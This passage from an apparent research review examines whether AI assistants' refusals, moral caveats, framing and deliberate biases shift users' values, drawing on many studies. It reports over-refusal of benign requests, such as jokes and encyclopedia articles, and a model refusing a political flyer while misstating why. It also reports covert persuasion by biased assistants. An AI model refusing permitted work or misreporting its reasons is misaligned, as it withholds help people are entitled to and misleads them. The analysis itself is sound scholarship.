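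An assistant has much less authority than a court to show what a society accepts. People heard about the ruling and knew that others had too, so they could reasonably think the norm had moved. A refusal reaches one person in private, and it comes from the product of a company with obvious reasons to be cautious. Assistants also differ in what they refuse, so someone who is refused by one and helped by another mainly learns about assistants, not about what society accepts. On the prompts Li and colleagues used, the most reluctant model complied fully or partly 8 percent of the time, and the most willing 38 percent.

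On the other hand, the court ruled once, while an assistant can express the same disapproval to the same person many times. Some users may also believe that a model trained on a vast amount of writing knows what people in general think, and treat its disapproval as evidence of public opinion. If so, refusals could change perceived norms without changing attitudes, as the ruling did. This hypothesis seems quite possible to me, but there is little direct evidence for it.

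### When people want moral advice

People accept moral advice from assistants when facing a dilemma. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, ran three studies of everyday choices between self-interest and helping others. In the first, participants read advice written by a language model, but the researchers told some of them that it came from a human philosopher. Participants rated the supposed philosopher as more trustworthy, but the advice persuaded them just as much when they thought it came from an AI. In the second, participants first used a real model set up to give either sensible answers or inappropriate, rambling ones. The quality of these answers did not affect how persuasive its advice was.

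The recommendations in the third study came with good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons. Good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons did, though absurd ones may have put them off. *Justification optional*, a larger experiment with 1,269 people, similarly reports that people accepted reasoned advice no more readily than unreasoned advice, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or from a human moral adviser.

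Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the AI, adopting a view because the adviser holds it rather than because they have weighed the reasons. If they are right, a bare "I can't help with that" might influence a user as much as a refusal with a moral argument. But their evidence is mixed. They predicted that if people defer, a more credible adviser would persuade them more and reasons would make little difference, but only the second prediction held. They suggest that people judge each reply separately and accept it if it seems good enough. Alternatively, a bare recommendation may prompt people to think of reasons themselves, in which case the advice influences them without deference.

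People may also find dilemmas unpleasant and welcome any advice that settles them. This would explain why reasons add so little, and it would limit what the studies imply for routine remarks. The cook who asks how long to boil a lobster isn't facing a dilemma, so a remark about cruelty doesn't settle one for her, though it might still influence a cook who already had doubts. In either case, these studies concern judgements of particular choices, which are attitudes rather than values.

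### When people resist

The psychologist Jack Brehm described reactance in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966). On his account, people trying to restore a threatened freedom may do the forbidden thing, find it more attractive or become hostile to whoever made the threat. The reaction is stronger when the freedom matters more to them, and it occurs only if they believed they had that freedom.

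This suggests that many refusals should provoke only mild reactance. Someone who never expected an assistant to help with a bomb loses nothing she counted on, and a user who is refused a doctor's note can still write it herself. Telling people what to do threatens their freedom more directly.

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, tested this with 158 people in the United States. Each participant imagined being about to break a sensible resolution. For example, they had high blood pressure and had decided to eat better, but now wanted fast food. They typed this plan to a chatbot, which replied in one of three styles. In the direct style, the chatbot said they should not eat the meal and should eat fruit, vegetables and grains. In the polite style, it asked whether they had considered something healthier. In the third, it hesitated and let a criticism slip out before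 correcting itself. Everyone did this twice, once for a personal matter and once for a public one, such as flying, saving water or voting.

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their anger at 2.45 on average after the direct message and 1.73 after the polite one. They rated the threat to their freedom at 2.75 and 2.00, respectively, and the message's persuasiveness at 2.62 and 3.44. Cohen's d for these differences was between 0.70 and 0.81, close to the conventional threshold for a large effect. The researchers also coded what participants wrote about their plans. After the direct message, 52 percent of answers described no effect on the plan and 11 percent described an intention to change it. After the polite message, the figures were 27 and 33 percent. One participant wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", despite knowing it was right.

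Even so, the average anger rating after a direct message was well below the middle of the scale, so most participants were probably not very angry. Because every group received a message, the experiment also can't show whether direct messages pushed people further from the advice or had no effect. Politeness may not explain the whole difference either, because the polite messages often gave a reason, such as that a meal would be healthier, and the direct ones usually didn't.

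The version with the slip shows that people can feel pressure and still respond to it. Participants found it about as threatening to their freedom as the direct version, at 2.83, but 22 percent of answers described an intention to change. One participant wrote, "Even though it is a robot I don't want to disappoint it". This is normative influence in Deutsch and Gerard's sense, and it suggests that at least some people care about a chatbot's expectations.

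Recent refusals are blunt and unapologetic, like the direct style. But "I won't write that" leaves the user free to act, so the results probably apply better to moral remarks that tell people how to behave, such as "You should not do that." Cox and colleagues also cite research on making direct requests less threatening. More people complied when the speaker added that they were free to refuse than when the speaker made only a direct or a polite request. If this holds for assistants, a moral remark that ends with "but it's your choice" may have more influence than one without it.

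### Disliking a refusal

People clearly dislike refusals. Pasch compared how often different kinds of answer won, lost or tied in Chatbot Arena:

| Kind of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answers, but raises an ethical concern | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Answers, but mentions a technical limit | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
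| Refuses for a technical reason | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Refuses for an ethical reason | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Answers that raise an ethical concern do well overall partly because they are sometimes compared with refusals. After controlling for model, answer length and other differences, Pasch estimates that an ethical concern lowers an answer's chance of winning by 7 percentage points, while an ethical refusal lowers it by 37. Most of the penalty for refusing therefore comes from withholding help. The small penalty for adding a moral remark to a useful answer suggests that many users tolerate or ignore the remark.

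The low score for ethical refusals does not prove that people hate moralising, because the category includes replies with no moral judgement, such as "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request" in answer to a question about hacking. Longer ethical refusals also did better than short ones, which is odd if people mainly object to lectures, though the longer replies may have included explanations or alternatives.

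People minded ethical refusals somewhat less when the request was plainly bad. These refusals won 11 percent of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt, and 7 percent when it hadn't. About 70 percent of the refusals were for prompts the tool had not flagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao similarly found that trust in a chatbot depends partly on whether its manner suits the severity of the situation, as reported in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026). A stern reply to a trivial request should therefore earn little trust.

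Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested reactions more directly, collecting 3,840 ratings from 480 people. Participants imagined asking a harmless-looking question with a good or bad motive, such as wanting classic jokes either for a light-hearted book or to offend some group. They then rated a prewritten reply on scales from 1 to 7. A full answer scored 5.52 for satisfaction. A flat refusal scored about 3.5 points lower, and a refusal with an explanation about 2.7 points lower. The best-liked refusal was a deliberately vague answer that showed no judgement and gave no sign that anything was being withheld, which scored only 1.4 points lower than a full answer.

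Participants also rated how ethically appropriate each reply was, and gave flat refusals much lower scores than full answers. The motive they imagined having made almost no difference. Zheng and colleagues take this to show that what a model does shapes users' ethical judgements, but the ratings are not evidence that participants' values changed, because the question was about the chatbot's conduct. Someone can think a chatbot was wrong to withhold a joke without changing their view of offensive jokes.

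Users' irritation at a refusal is not evidence that their values stayed the same. A driver can resent a fine for parking in a bus lane and still come to think that people shouldn't park there. To find out whether a refusal has influenced someone, researchers would have to ask what she thinks of the act itself, preferably after her irritation has worn off.

### Who is likely to accept, ignore or resist

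The evidence that people accept an assistant's moral views is strongest for people who are undecided and looking for advice. Two sets of experiments found that people accept an assistant's moral recommendation about as readily without reasons as with them, and learning that it came from a machine did little to reduce its influence. This makes premise 2 plausible when people ask for advice, at least for their judgement of the case at hand.

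Resistance is most likely when people have already made up their minds and the assistant tells them bluntly to do something else. It may also be stronger on public questions. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, direct messages were less persuasive about matters such as voting and flying (2.39) than about personal ones (2.84). One participant objected that the chatbot shouldn't be pushing them to vote. The evidence shows annoyance and failed persuasion, but not that people's views moved in the opposite direction.

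The best guess is that a user who gets an unrequested moral remark in an otherwise helpful answer will be indifferent to it. She has no dilemma to settle, the remark doesn't restrict her, and Chatbot Arena users penalised such answers only slightly. The evidence for this guess is weak because none of these studies measured users' views of the act before and after such a remark. The main exception is probably someone who already shares the value the remark expresses. The few participants who said they would follow a direct message mostly described it as a reminder of something they cared about, which fits the finding that nudges work mainly on people who already favour the option.

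Perceived norms could be another exception. None of the studies of refusals described above measured what participants thought other people approved of, so they would not have detected a change in a user's perception of the norm if her own opinion stayed the same.

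## Framing and agenda-setting: which considerations an answer brings up or leaves out

An answer can affect how much users care about something just by mentioning it. Suppose an assistant brings up animal welfare in every answer about cooking meat but takes no side, giving the case for free-range chicken one day and noting its higher price another day. A user who cooks a lot could come to see animal welfare as a major issue without changing her mind about whether eating meat is wrong. Researchers who study the news call this agenda-setting, which means influencing which issues people think are important rather than what they think about them.

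Opposing judgements about animal welfare might cancel each other out, but both draw attention to the subject. So even if an assistant is even-handed on every issue it raises, its choice of issues could still have the consistent lean that premise 1 requires.

### Does the news set people's priorities?

The best-known statement of agenda-setting comes from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote in *The Press and Foreign Policy* (1963) that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested this in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential election. They asked 100 undecided voters to name the main issues, and compared the answers with each issue's coverage in the newspapers, news magazines and television news available there. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of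 Mass Media* (1972), they reported a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. This is less remarkable than it looks, because they compared only a handful of issues. In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs counts more than 300 later studies and puts the vast majority of correlations at 0.5 or higher.

A correlation between news coverage and readers' priorities can't show which influenced the other. Editors may cover what their readers already worry about because it sells papers, or an event such as a war may worry both editors and readers. Either would produce a close match even if no readers took their priorities from the news.

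Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, got around this by altering the news. Residents of New Haven came to an office at Yale on six consecutive days. They filled in questionnaires on the first and last days and watched an evening newscast on each of the four days in between. They believed they were seeing the previous night's news, but the researchers had spliced in old stories about one national problem.

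In the first experiment, 13 people saw four stories, lasting 18 minutes in all, about weaknesses in American defence. They ranked defence sixth in importance out of eight problems before the broadcasts and second afterwards. Its rank did not change among the 15 people who saw no such stories. In the second experiment, defence rose from sixth to fourth among people who saw stories about it, and pollution rose from fifth to second. Extra stories about inflation had no effect, probably because viewers had already rated its importance at 18.5 out of 20.

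These groups were tiny, and the researchers measured importance only a day after the last broadcast. But they assigned the viewing sessions at random, so the viewers' existing worries can't easily explain the result.

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, did something similar with real news. They recruited 48 mostly small American outlets and had groups of them prepare stories on a policy area such as immigration or water. For each set of stories, they chose two similar, consecutive weeks and randomly picked one for publication. The stories led to about 13,000 extra social media posts on the policy area over the week. The researchers describe this as a 62.7 percent increase, but that figure compares the week's extra posts with a single day's total. Compared with a whole week's total, the increase is about 9 percent.

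What people post about isn't quite the same as what they think is important. The stories also went beyond agenda-setting and moved the balance of opinion by several percentage points, according to the Harvard Gazette. Later experiments with a major outlet seem to have found smaller effects. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four of them, on subjects including crime and the economy, and concludes, as its title indicates, that the influence was limited.

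### Agenda-setting, priming and framing

If a local newspaper runs a story about potholes every day for a month, readers may come to think that potholes are one of the town's biggest problems, which is called agenda-setting. They may also start judging the mayor mainly by the state of the roads. This is priming, a change in the standard by which people judge something. Framing is how the stories present the potholes, for example as a danger to cyclists or as a waste of public money.

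Priming can change people's overall judgment without changing their view of the facts. McCombs cites the Gulf War, when heavy television coverage coincided with a shift in the basis of President George H. W. Bush's popularity from the economy to foreign policy. He also describes a series of experiments by Iyengar and Kinder in which viewers who saw many stories about an issue gave more weight to the president's handling of it when rating him overall. The effect was larger when the stories emphasized his responsibility for the problem. By analogy, an assistant that links animal suffering to a user's own shopping should prime her more than one that mentions it as a fact about farming.

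Priming comes closest of the three to a change in values because it increases the weight a person gives one consideration, though perhaps only while that consideration is fresh in their mind.

Researchers most often cite Robert Entman's definition of framing, from *Framing* (1993). He defines it as selecting some aspects of something and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, whether it is wrong or what to do about it. Framing is hard to separate from agenda-setting. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, note that their field moved closer to framing when researchers began to study which attributes of an issue get attention as well as which issues do.

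Framing can strongly affect a single answer. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault described a survey about whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. Support was 85 percent when the question stressed free speech and 45 percent when it stressed the risk of violence. The wording drew attention to one of two things people already cared about, and probably changed few minds about free speech or violence.

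In ordinary politics, people usually hear more than one side. Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested what happens when frames compete in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They found that competition alters the influence of frames without eliminating it, that opposing frames of similar strength tend to offset each other, and that a frame's quality mattered more than how often people encountered it. The last finding counts against the argument about assistants, which depends on weak signals gaining force through repetition. However, when an answer leaves out a consideration, that consideration can't compete with the ones the answer includes.

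### Is an assistant like a newspaper?

The most obvious difference between assistants and newspapers is that an assistant's users choose the topic. A newspaper can put pollution in front of someone who only wanted the football results, but an assistant mostly talks about what the user has asked about. It is therefore poorly placed to decide which issues users think about, and more likely to influence them through which aspects of a topic it brings up. McCombs reports a related finding for news, a correlation of 0.78 between how Japanese newspapers presented eight aspects of global environmental problems and how Tokyo residents thought about them. As in Chapel Hill, the correlation doesn't show whether the newspapers influenced the residents or the reverse.

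Assistants also have no equivalent of a newspaper's front page, where headline size and story order show readers what editors consider important. An assistant's answer shows only what it treats as important within one question. Its answers are also private. What King, Schneer and White measured included people responding to one another in public, and nothing comparable happens when an assistant adds a line to one person's recipe.

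But agenda-setting doesn't seem to require the whole public to see the same news. In the Yale experiments, only the participants saw the altered newscasts, and their priorities still changed. So the privacy of an assistant's answers probably limits their effect on public debate more than their effect on what an individual user cares about.

People also differ in how open they are to agenda-setting. McCombs attributes this to their "need for orientation", which is high when a subject seems relevant to them and they are uncertain about it. In one study, the correlation between television's priorities and people's own was 0.05 for those with a low need for orientation, 0.41 for those with a moderate need and 0.55 for those with a high need. Even heavy coverage can fail to influence people if they think the subject is irrelevant. McCombs gives the example of the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal, which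 most Americans refused to treat as a basis for judging how the president was governing.

People consult assistants about subjects that matter to them and that they are unsure about, and how far an answer can set their agenda probably depends on what they are unsure about. Someone asking whether to take a job or leave a partner is more exposed than someone asking how long to roast a chicken, because she may not know which considerations are relevant and is relying on the answer to supply them. The person roasting the chicken needs a roasting time, and perhaps no guidance on how the chicken lived.

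The amount and pace of exposure also differ. Viewers who moved defence up two places in the second Yale experiment had seen 17 minutes of stories about defence in four days. If a remark about animal welfare takes ten seconds to read, a user would need about a hundred answers with such a remark to spend as long on the subject, probably spread over months.

### What assistants bring up

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published the largest catalogue of the considerations in an assistant's answers. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for interpretation as well as facts. They had a Claude model list the values in each one. They define a value as any normative consideration that seems to influence the answer. For example, if a user complains that her job doesn't match her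 role and Claude suggests that she reshape it, the label might be "personal agency".

They found 3,307 different values, and at least one in nearly every conversation. This supports premise 1 less than it might seem to, because the most common values were helpfulness (23.4 percent of conversations), professionalism (22.9), transparency (17.4), clarity (16.6) and thoroughness (14.3). These mostly describe work done well, and it is hard to see how a clear and thorough answer would push a user towards one side of a moral question. At most, someone who has an assistant make every email clearer and more professional might come to care more about those qualities.

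The less common values depended heavily on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in answers about controversial events and "human agency" in discussions of the ethics of technology. A person who often asked about relationships would therefore have met the same concern repeatedly. Claude also tended to mirror users' values, for example by bringing up authenticity when the user did. It strongly resisted a user's values in only 3 percent of conversations, mostly when the request was likely to break the company's rules. It more often reframed them in conversations about relationships and personal wellbeing, acknowledging the user's concern and then directing her towards another way of seeing it. Reframing is the kind of answer most likely to change which considerations a user thinks about, and people are often unsure of themselves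 in these conversations.

Nine in ten of the catalogued conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. A Claude model also labelled Claude's answers, though human reviewers agreed with the labels 98.8 percent of the time. More importantly, the catalogue describes only the answers, and Huang and colleagues did not test whether users adopted anything from them.

Assistants can also emphasise some parts of a subject and neglect others. The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* summarises a study of what chatbots suggest about environmental problems. The chatbots stressed the responsibility of governments, played down businesses, investors and social justice, and largely ignored indigenous and local knowledge. A user might disagree with every proposal and still come to see climate change as a problem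 for governments to solve.

### What assistants leave out

Omissions are harder to notice, because a user would need to know what a fuller answer contained. Refusals are the easiest omissions for researchers to count. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models every two weeks to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues. Between July and September 2025, refusal rates ranged from 1.2 percent for GPT-5 to 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1. The Chinese model DeepSeek refused about 2.5 percent overall, but 31 percent of articles on subjects politically sensitive in China. GPT-5 refused 0.4 percent of those articles.

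Some refusal rates changed without any announcement. In the second half of August, GPT-4.1 went from refusing 20 percent of articles on Israel's image in the world to refusing 60 percent. Early in September, GPT-5 went from refusing no articles on abortion to refusing 20 percent. Each topic had only about ten articles, and the rise for abortion came from two of them, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". But the rise probably wasn't due to chance, since GPT-4.1 also began refusing articles on abortion, and when the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for "History of abortion" another hundred times, it refused every time.

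This is weak evidence about agenda-setting. Hardly anyone asks an assistant to recite an encyclopedia article, and a model that won't repeat one may still summarise it. About 70 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals cited length. That may not have been the real reason, since the model declined an article on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long but repeated longer ones more than 380 times. The sudden changes are also some evidence against a consistent lean. If a company's model avoids a subject in September and discusses it freely by December, users have little time to learn that the subject is off limits.

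Refusals to criticise governments show a clearer pattern. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, put seven kinds of request to ten models in March 2026 for its report *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The requests concerned leaders and institutions in five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

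| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| A critical protest flyer or satirical poem | 14% | 34% |
| A yes-or-no opinion on a leader or government | 41% | 41% |
| A justification of violence, or satire depicting it | 94% | 92% |

The requests came from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump but refused all five against Xi Jinping, once explaining that it couldn't make one about him "or any other political leader". A user who saw only that refusal would get a false idea of what the assistant does, and perhaps of what is normal. Local law can't fully explain the refusals, because Taiwan, which protects free speech, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places.

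Answers that gave an opinion were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments than restrictive ones, and they often mentioned democratic values or civic duty. They were also more likely to advise against protesting restrictive governments, but usually because protest there is dangerous or illegal rather than out of approval for the government. Both considerations are sensible, but a user who asks about protests in several countries would read about duty in some cases and danger in others, and might come to think of protest under a repressive government mainly as a risk to avoid.

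The Oversight Board tested models directly, with the cloud providers' extra safety filters switched off, so people using the companies' own apps may see different answers. It also asked only in English, and answers can differ by language. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes research in which ChatGPT was asked whether China is a democracy. When asked in English, it answered that China is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on how you define democracy.

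### A preference for what already exists

Some chatbot biases, such as a preference for the status quo, favour no particular party or cause. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović gave six chatbots a series of policy dilemmas, each in two versions. In an example from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1 percent, and the chatbot advises against it. In the other version, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, and the same chatbot advises keeping it.

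The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 percent. Across 28,800 answers, the chatbots recommended going ahead about 70 percent of the time when a plan already existed and about 34 percent of the time when the plan was new. Another study found something similar for moral dilemmas. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, models were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing, even when acting might help more people.

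This is probably the best evidence of a consistent lean in anything assistants say about politics. Only 6.2 percent of the variation in the policy answers depended on which chatbot gave them, so a user who switched assistants would encounter much the same preference. Because the preference is for whatever already exists, a user who absorbed it would become warier of change rather than more left-wing or right-wing. Wariness of change is much closer to a general value than an opinion about turbines is.

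There are reasons not to overstate this lean toward the status quo. People already prefer the status quo, often sensibly, so many users would hear only what they were already inclined to think. The dilemmas were also artificial, and the same researchers found no strong sign of the lean in recipes, 40 percent of which were vegetarian or vegan, or in advice on home heating.

### The missing experiment

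All of this research on assistants describes what they write. Agenda-setting also requires that users' priorities change as a result, and no published experiment seems to have shown that. The closest experiments measure other outcomes. Teng and colleagues, for example, asked people how immoral certain acts were and how severely they should be punished, and found changes in the area the chatbot had discussed. But someone can come to judge an act more harshly without thinking the issue is more important.

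Researchers could test for agenda-setting by giving people a cooking assistant for three months and randomly assigning them to one of three versions. One would never mention animal welfare, another would mention it often without taking a side, and the third would argue for it. Before the trial and some weeks after it, participants would name the most important problems facing the country, a standard polling question, and say whether eating meat is wrong. If the even-handed version moved animal welfare up the list without changing opinions about meat, that would be agenda-setting. Researchers could test for priming by asking participants to rate a supermarket on its prices, quality and treatment of animals, and then overall. If priming occurred, the treatment of animals would count for more in the overall rating among people whose assistant had often mentioned animal welfare.

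The research on news suggests that any effect should be largest among people who think animal welfare might matter but haven't worked out how much. Committed vegetarians may already rate it so highly that their rating can't rise much, like the viewers who were already worried about inflation. Cooks who consider the subject irrelevant would probably skip the line about it.

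## Experiments with assistants that favour one side

Most experiments on whether assistants change users' minds have used assistants that researchers deliberately biased. This is a sensible way to start testing premise 2, because if a strong bias changed nobody's mind, a passing remark about lobsters probably wouldn't either. Strong biases do change people's minds, at least for a while. It is much harder to infer from this how the weaker signals in ordinary answers affect users.

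### Writing with a biased assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that started much of this research. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a post about whether social media is good for society, on a page that looked like the discussion site Reddit. About a third wrote without help. The rest had an assistant running on GPT-3, an early large language model, which suggested how their text might continue whenever they paused. They could accept its suggestions word by word. For about half of these people, the researchers set the assistant to argue that social media is good for society, and for the others, that it is bad.

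The researchers deliberately made the bias strong. At first, the model tended to follow any opinion that a participant expressed forcefully, so the researchers inserted hidden instructions into the text to steer it back to the intended side. In the end, 86 percent of the complete sentences it suggested took that side.

Participants who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side in their posts as the control group, who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. Attitudes shifted by d = 0.22 with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, much less than the shift in what people wrote, which was about 0.5.

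Some participants probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, since those who wrote fastest were the most affected. But this can't explain the whole effect, because participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves, and the posts of people who took four to six minutes still shifted by d = 0.34.

Jakesch and colleagues call this kind of influence "latent persuasion". A model produces some opinions more often than others, which makes them easier to express, and its users drift towards them. Unlike ordinary persuasion, where someone composes a message to convince an audience, this can happen without anyone intending it, so the idea fits an assistant that favours one side by accident of training.

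Few participants noticed the bias. Only 10 percent of those whose assistant shared their view said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 percent of those whose assistant contradicted their view. When the researchers asked people after the task what they had thought before it, the answers depended slightly on which assistant they had used. Some people may therefore have misremembered their old opinion, which would make a change hard for them to notice.

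How the assistant influenced people is less clear. The posts already differed between groups in the first sentence. If the assistant's arguments had gradually convinced people, their posts should have moved towards its side as they wrote. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people without firm views may infer what they think from what they have just written, which psychologists call self-perception. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a related change, in which people writing with AI evaluate and develop its ideas instead of searching their memory for their own. Either explanation would make writing with an assistant more likely to change someone's views than reading a caveat, such as a note that boiling a lobster alive is cruel.

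### Reading the same arguments, and being warned

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues compared the effects of writing with a biased assistant and reading its arguments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), which reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, some wrote with an assistant that suggested phrases in favour of testing, and others read a list of the assistant's arguments and then wrote without its help.

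Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who used the biased assistants ended up almost half a point closer to the assistants' side, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who had no such exposure. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant. So part of the influence came from writing with the assistant, and a routine caveat would not have that influence.

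But users' attitudes may shift without their writing the assistant's words. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports a shift even among the roughly 30 percent of participants who accepted no suggestions. This is suggestive, but these participants chose to reject the suggestions, so they may already have differed from the rest. They also had to read each suggestion while deciding what to write next, which takes more attention than skimming a remark at the end of a recipe.

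The second experiment followed 1,097 people whose opinions the researchers had recorded weeks earlier. Each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with a biased assistant moved from their earlier positions towards its side, and people without one did not. The 2023 experiment could not measure this change because it did not record opinions beforehand.

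Across the two experiments, about three-quarters of the participants who had an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they started and told others about it immediately afterwards, but neither approach made the shift smaller.

In another experiment, a warning did reduce persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk with a chatbot that tried to change their minds about politics. Some first read a short warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may stress one side of an issue. Without the warning, people moved 8.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the warning cut this by 48 percent. Also telling people which side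 the chatbot would take made no significant further difference.

Persuasion doesn't account for all of the 8.4 points, because the chatbot argued against the participant's starting view unless that view was near the middle, and people who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones the second time. But Orchinik and Rand decided at random who saw the warning, so their comparison between warned and unwarned people is sound. If some of the 8.4 points would have occurred without any persuasion, the warning removed even more than half of the actual persuasion.

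A likely reason that a warning worked in one experiment and failed in the other is that a warned person can discount an open argument more easily than an autocomplete suggestion, which arrives as the end of their own sentence. The wording may also matter. Science News compares the failed warning to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which does not mention persuasion.

An assistant's ordinary answer falls somewhere between the two cases. The user reads it as someone else's words, as in a debate, but when she asks for a recipe, for example, she has no particular reason to think the assistant is arguing for anything.

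### Rules, outcomes and twenty dilemmas

Lyu and colleagues built two assistants on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules, such as a duty not to harm people (deontology), and the other favoured whatever does the most good overall (utilitarianism). The study tested how much weight people give to each approach. That weight affects many different judgements, so it is closer to a value, in the sense of a general standard, than an opinion about fracking is.

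In their first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two assistants, averaging about 49 exchanges each, and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas a third time without help.

The scoring separates concern for outcomes from adherence to rules against harm, which can't be told apart from a single question. In ten dilemmas, a harmful act would bring a larger benefit, so the rules count against it and the outcome counts in its favour. In the other ten, a similar act would achieve less, and both count against it. Suppose someone rejects 90 percent of the harmful acts when they achieve little and 50 percent when they achieve a lot. Her outcome score is the difference, 0.4. Her rule score is 0.5 divided by 1 minus her outcome score (0.5/0.6), or about 0.83. It estimates how often she rejects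 harm when outcomes don't determine her answer.

| Difference between the two groups | Right after the discussions | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Rule score, higher with the rule-based assistant | d = 0.90 | d = 0.53 |
| Outcome score, higher with the outcome-based assistant | d = 0.98 | d = 0.73 |

These effects are large. Lyu and colleagues write that they lasted with only slight decay, but that understates the decay in the rule scores, where the difference shrank by about two-fifths in two weeks. Still, a difference of half a standard deviation two weeks after one set of conversations is striking.

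The two groups were similar at the start and the researchers assigned the assistants at random, so the later difference between the groups is convincing evidence of influence. But the study had no untreated group that simply answered the dilemmas three times, so it is hard to say how much each assistant itself changed its users' answers.

Reusing the dilemmas is a bigger problem. After two weeks, a participant might remember the answer she and the assistant had settled on and give it again. Lyu and colleagues think two weeks is long enough to limit this, and conclude that people had internalised the arguments. That may be right, but new dilemmas would have tested it much better. Without them, the study can't show whether someone's moral principles changed or only her 20 answers.

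Their second study, with 274 American participants, added a group who answered without an assistant. Compared with this group, people with the rule-based assistant had higher rule scores (d = 0.77), and those with the outcome-based assistant had higher outcome scores (d = 0.67). After the dilemmas, everyone rated 11 new policies that the assistants had not been instructed to discuss, including abortion rights, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists.

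Lyu and colleagues report that the rule-based assistant, by raising people's rule scores, made them less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies, by an estimated 0.2 to 0.5 points or so on a 7-point scale. Neither the left nor the right would like the whole list, so the pattern looks more like caution about change than a party preference. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people who dislike breaking moral rules often prefer to leave things as they are. The outcome-based assistant had no such effect.

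The policy result, if it holds, would be important because it would show influence spreading from one subject to others. But the evidence is indirect. The estimates combine the assistant's effect on rule scores with the correlation between rule scores and opposition to a policy, and only the effect on rule scores comes from random assignment. Religious people, for example, may have higher rule scores and also oppose abortion for religious reasons. In that case, raising someone's rule score might not change their view of abortion. Comparing average support for each policy between the groups would be a more direct test.

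### Pushing ratings towards the middle

Teng and colleagues make stronger claims, based on a smaller experiment with 53 people at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral eight acts were, such as a teacher hitting a sleepy student's hand with a ruler, on a scale from 1 to 9. They discussed four of the acts for five minutes each with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating. After rating the other four, they talked to a second chatbot about neutral topics, such as cats and dogs. They rated each act again straight after the conversation, and 47 of them did so again about two weeks later.

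The chatbot pushed ratings above 5 down and ratings below 5 up, but ratings tend to move that way by themselves, an effect called regression to the mean. Someone who rates an act at 8 partly because she is in a bad mood or misread the question will probably give a lower number when asked again. Averaging all the ratings in the control condition hides this effect, because the falls in high ratings cancel out the rises in low ones.

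Teng and colleagues were aware of this problem and split the control ratings into high and low in a supplementary analysis. Immediately after the conversations, neither group had changed significantly, while the ratings the chatbot targeted had moved in the direction it favoured. Drift therefore doesn't explain the immediate effect, although the evidence for high ratings was only just significant (p = 0.045, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

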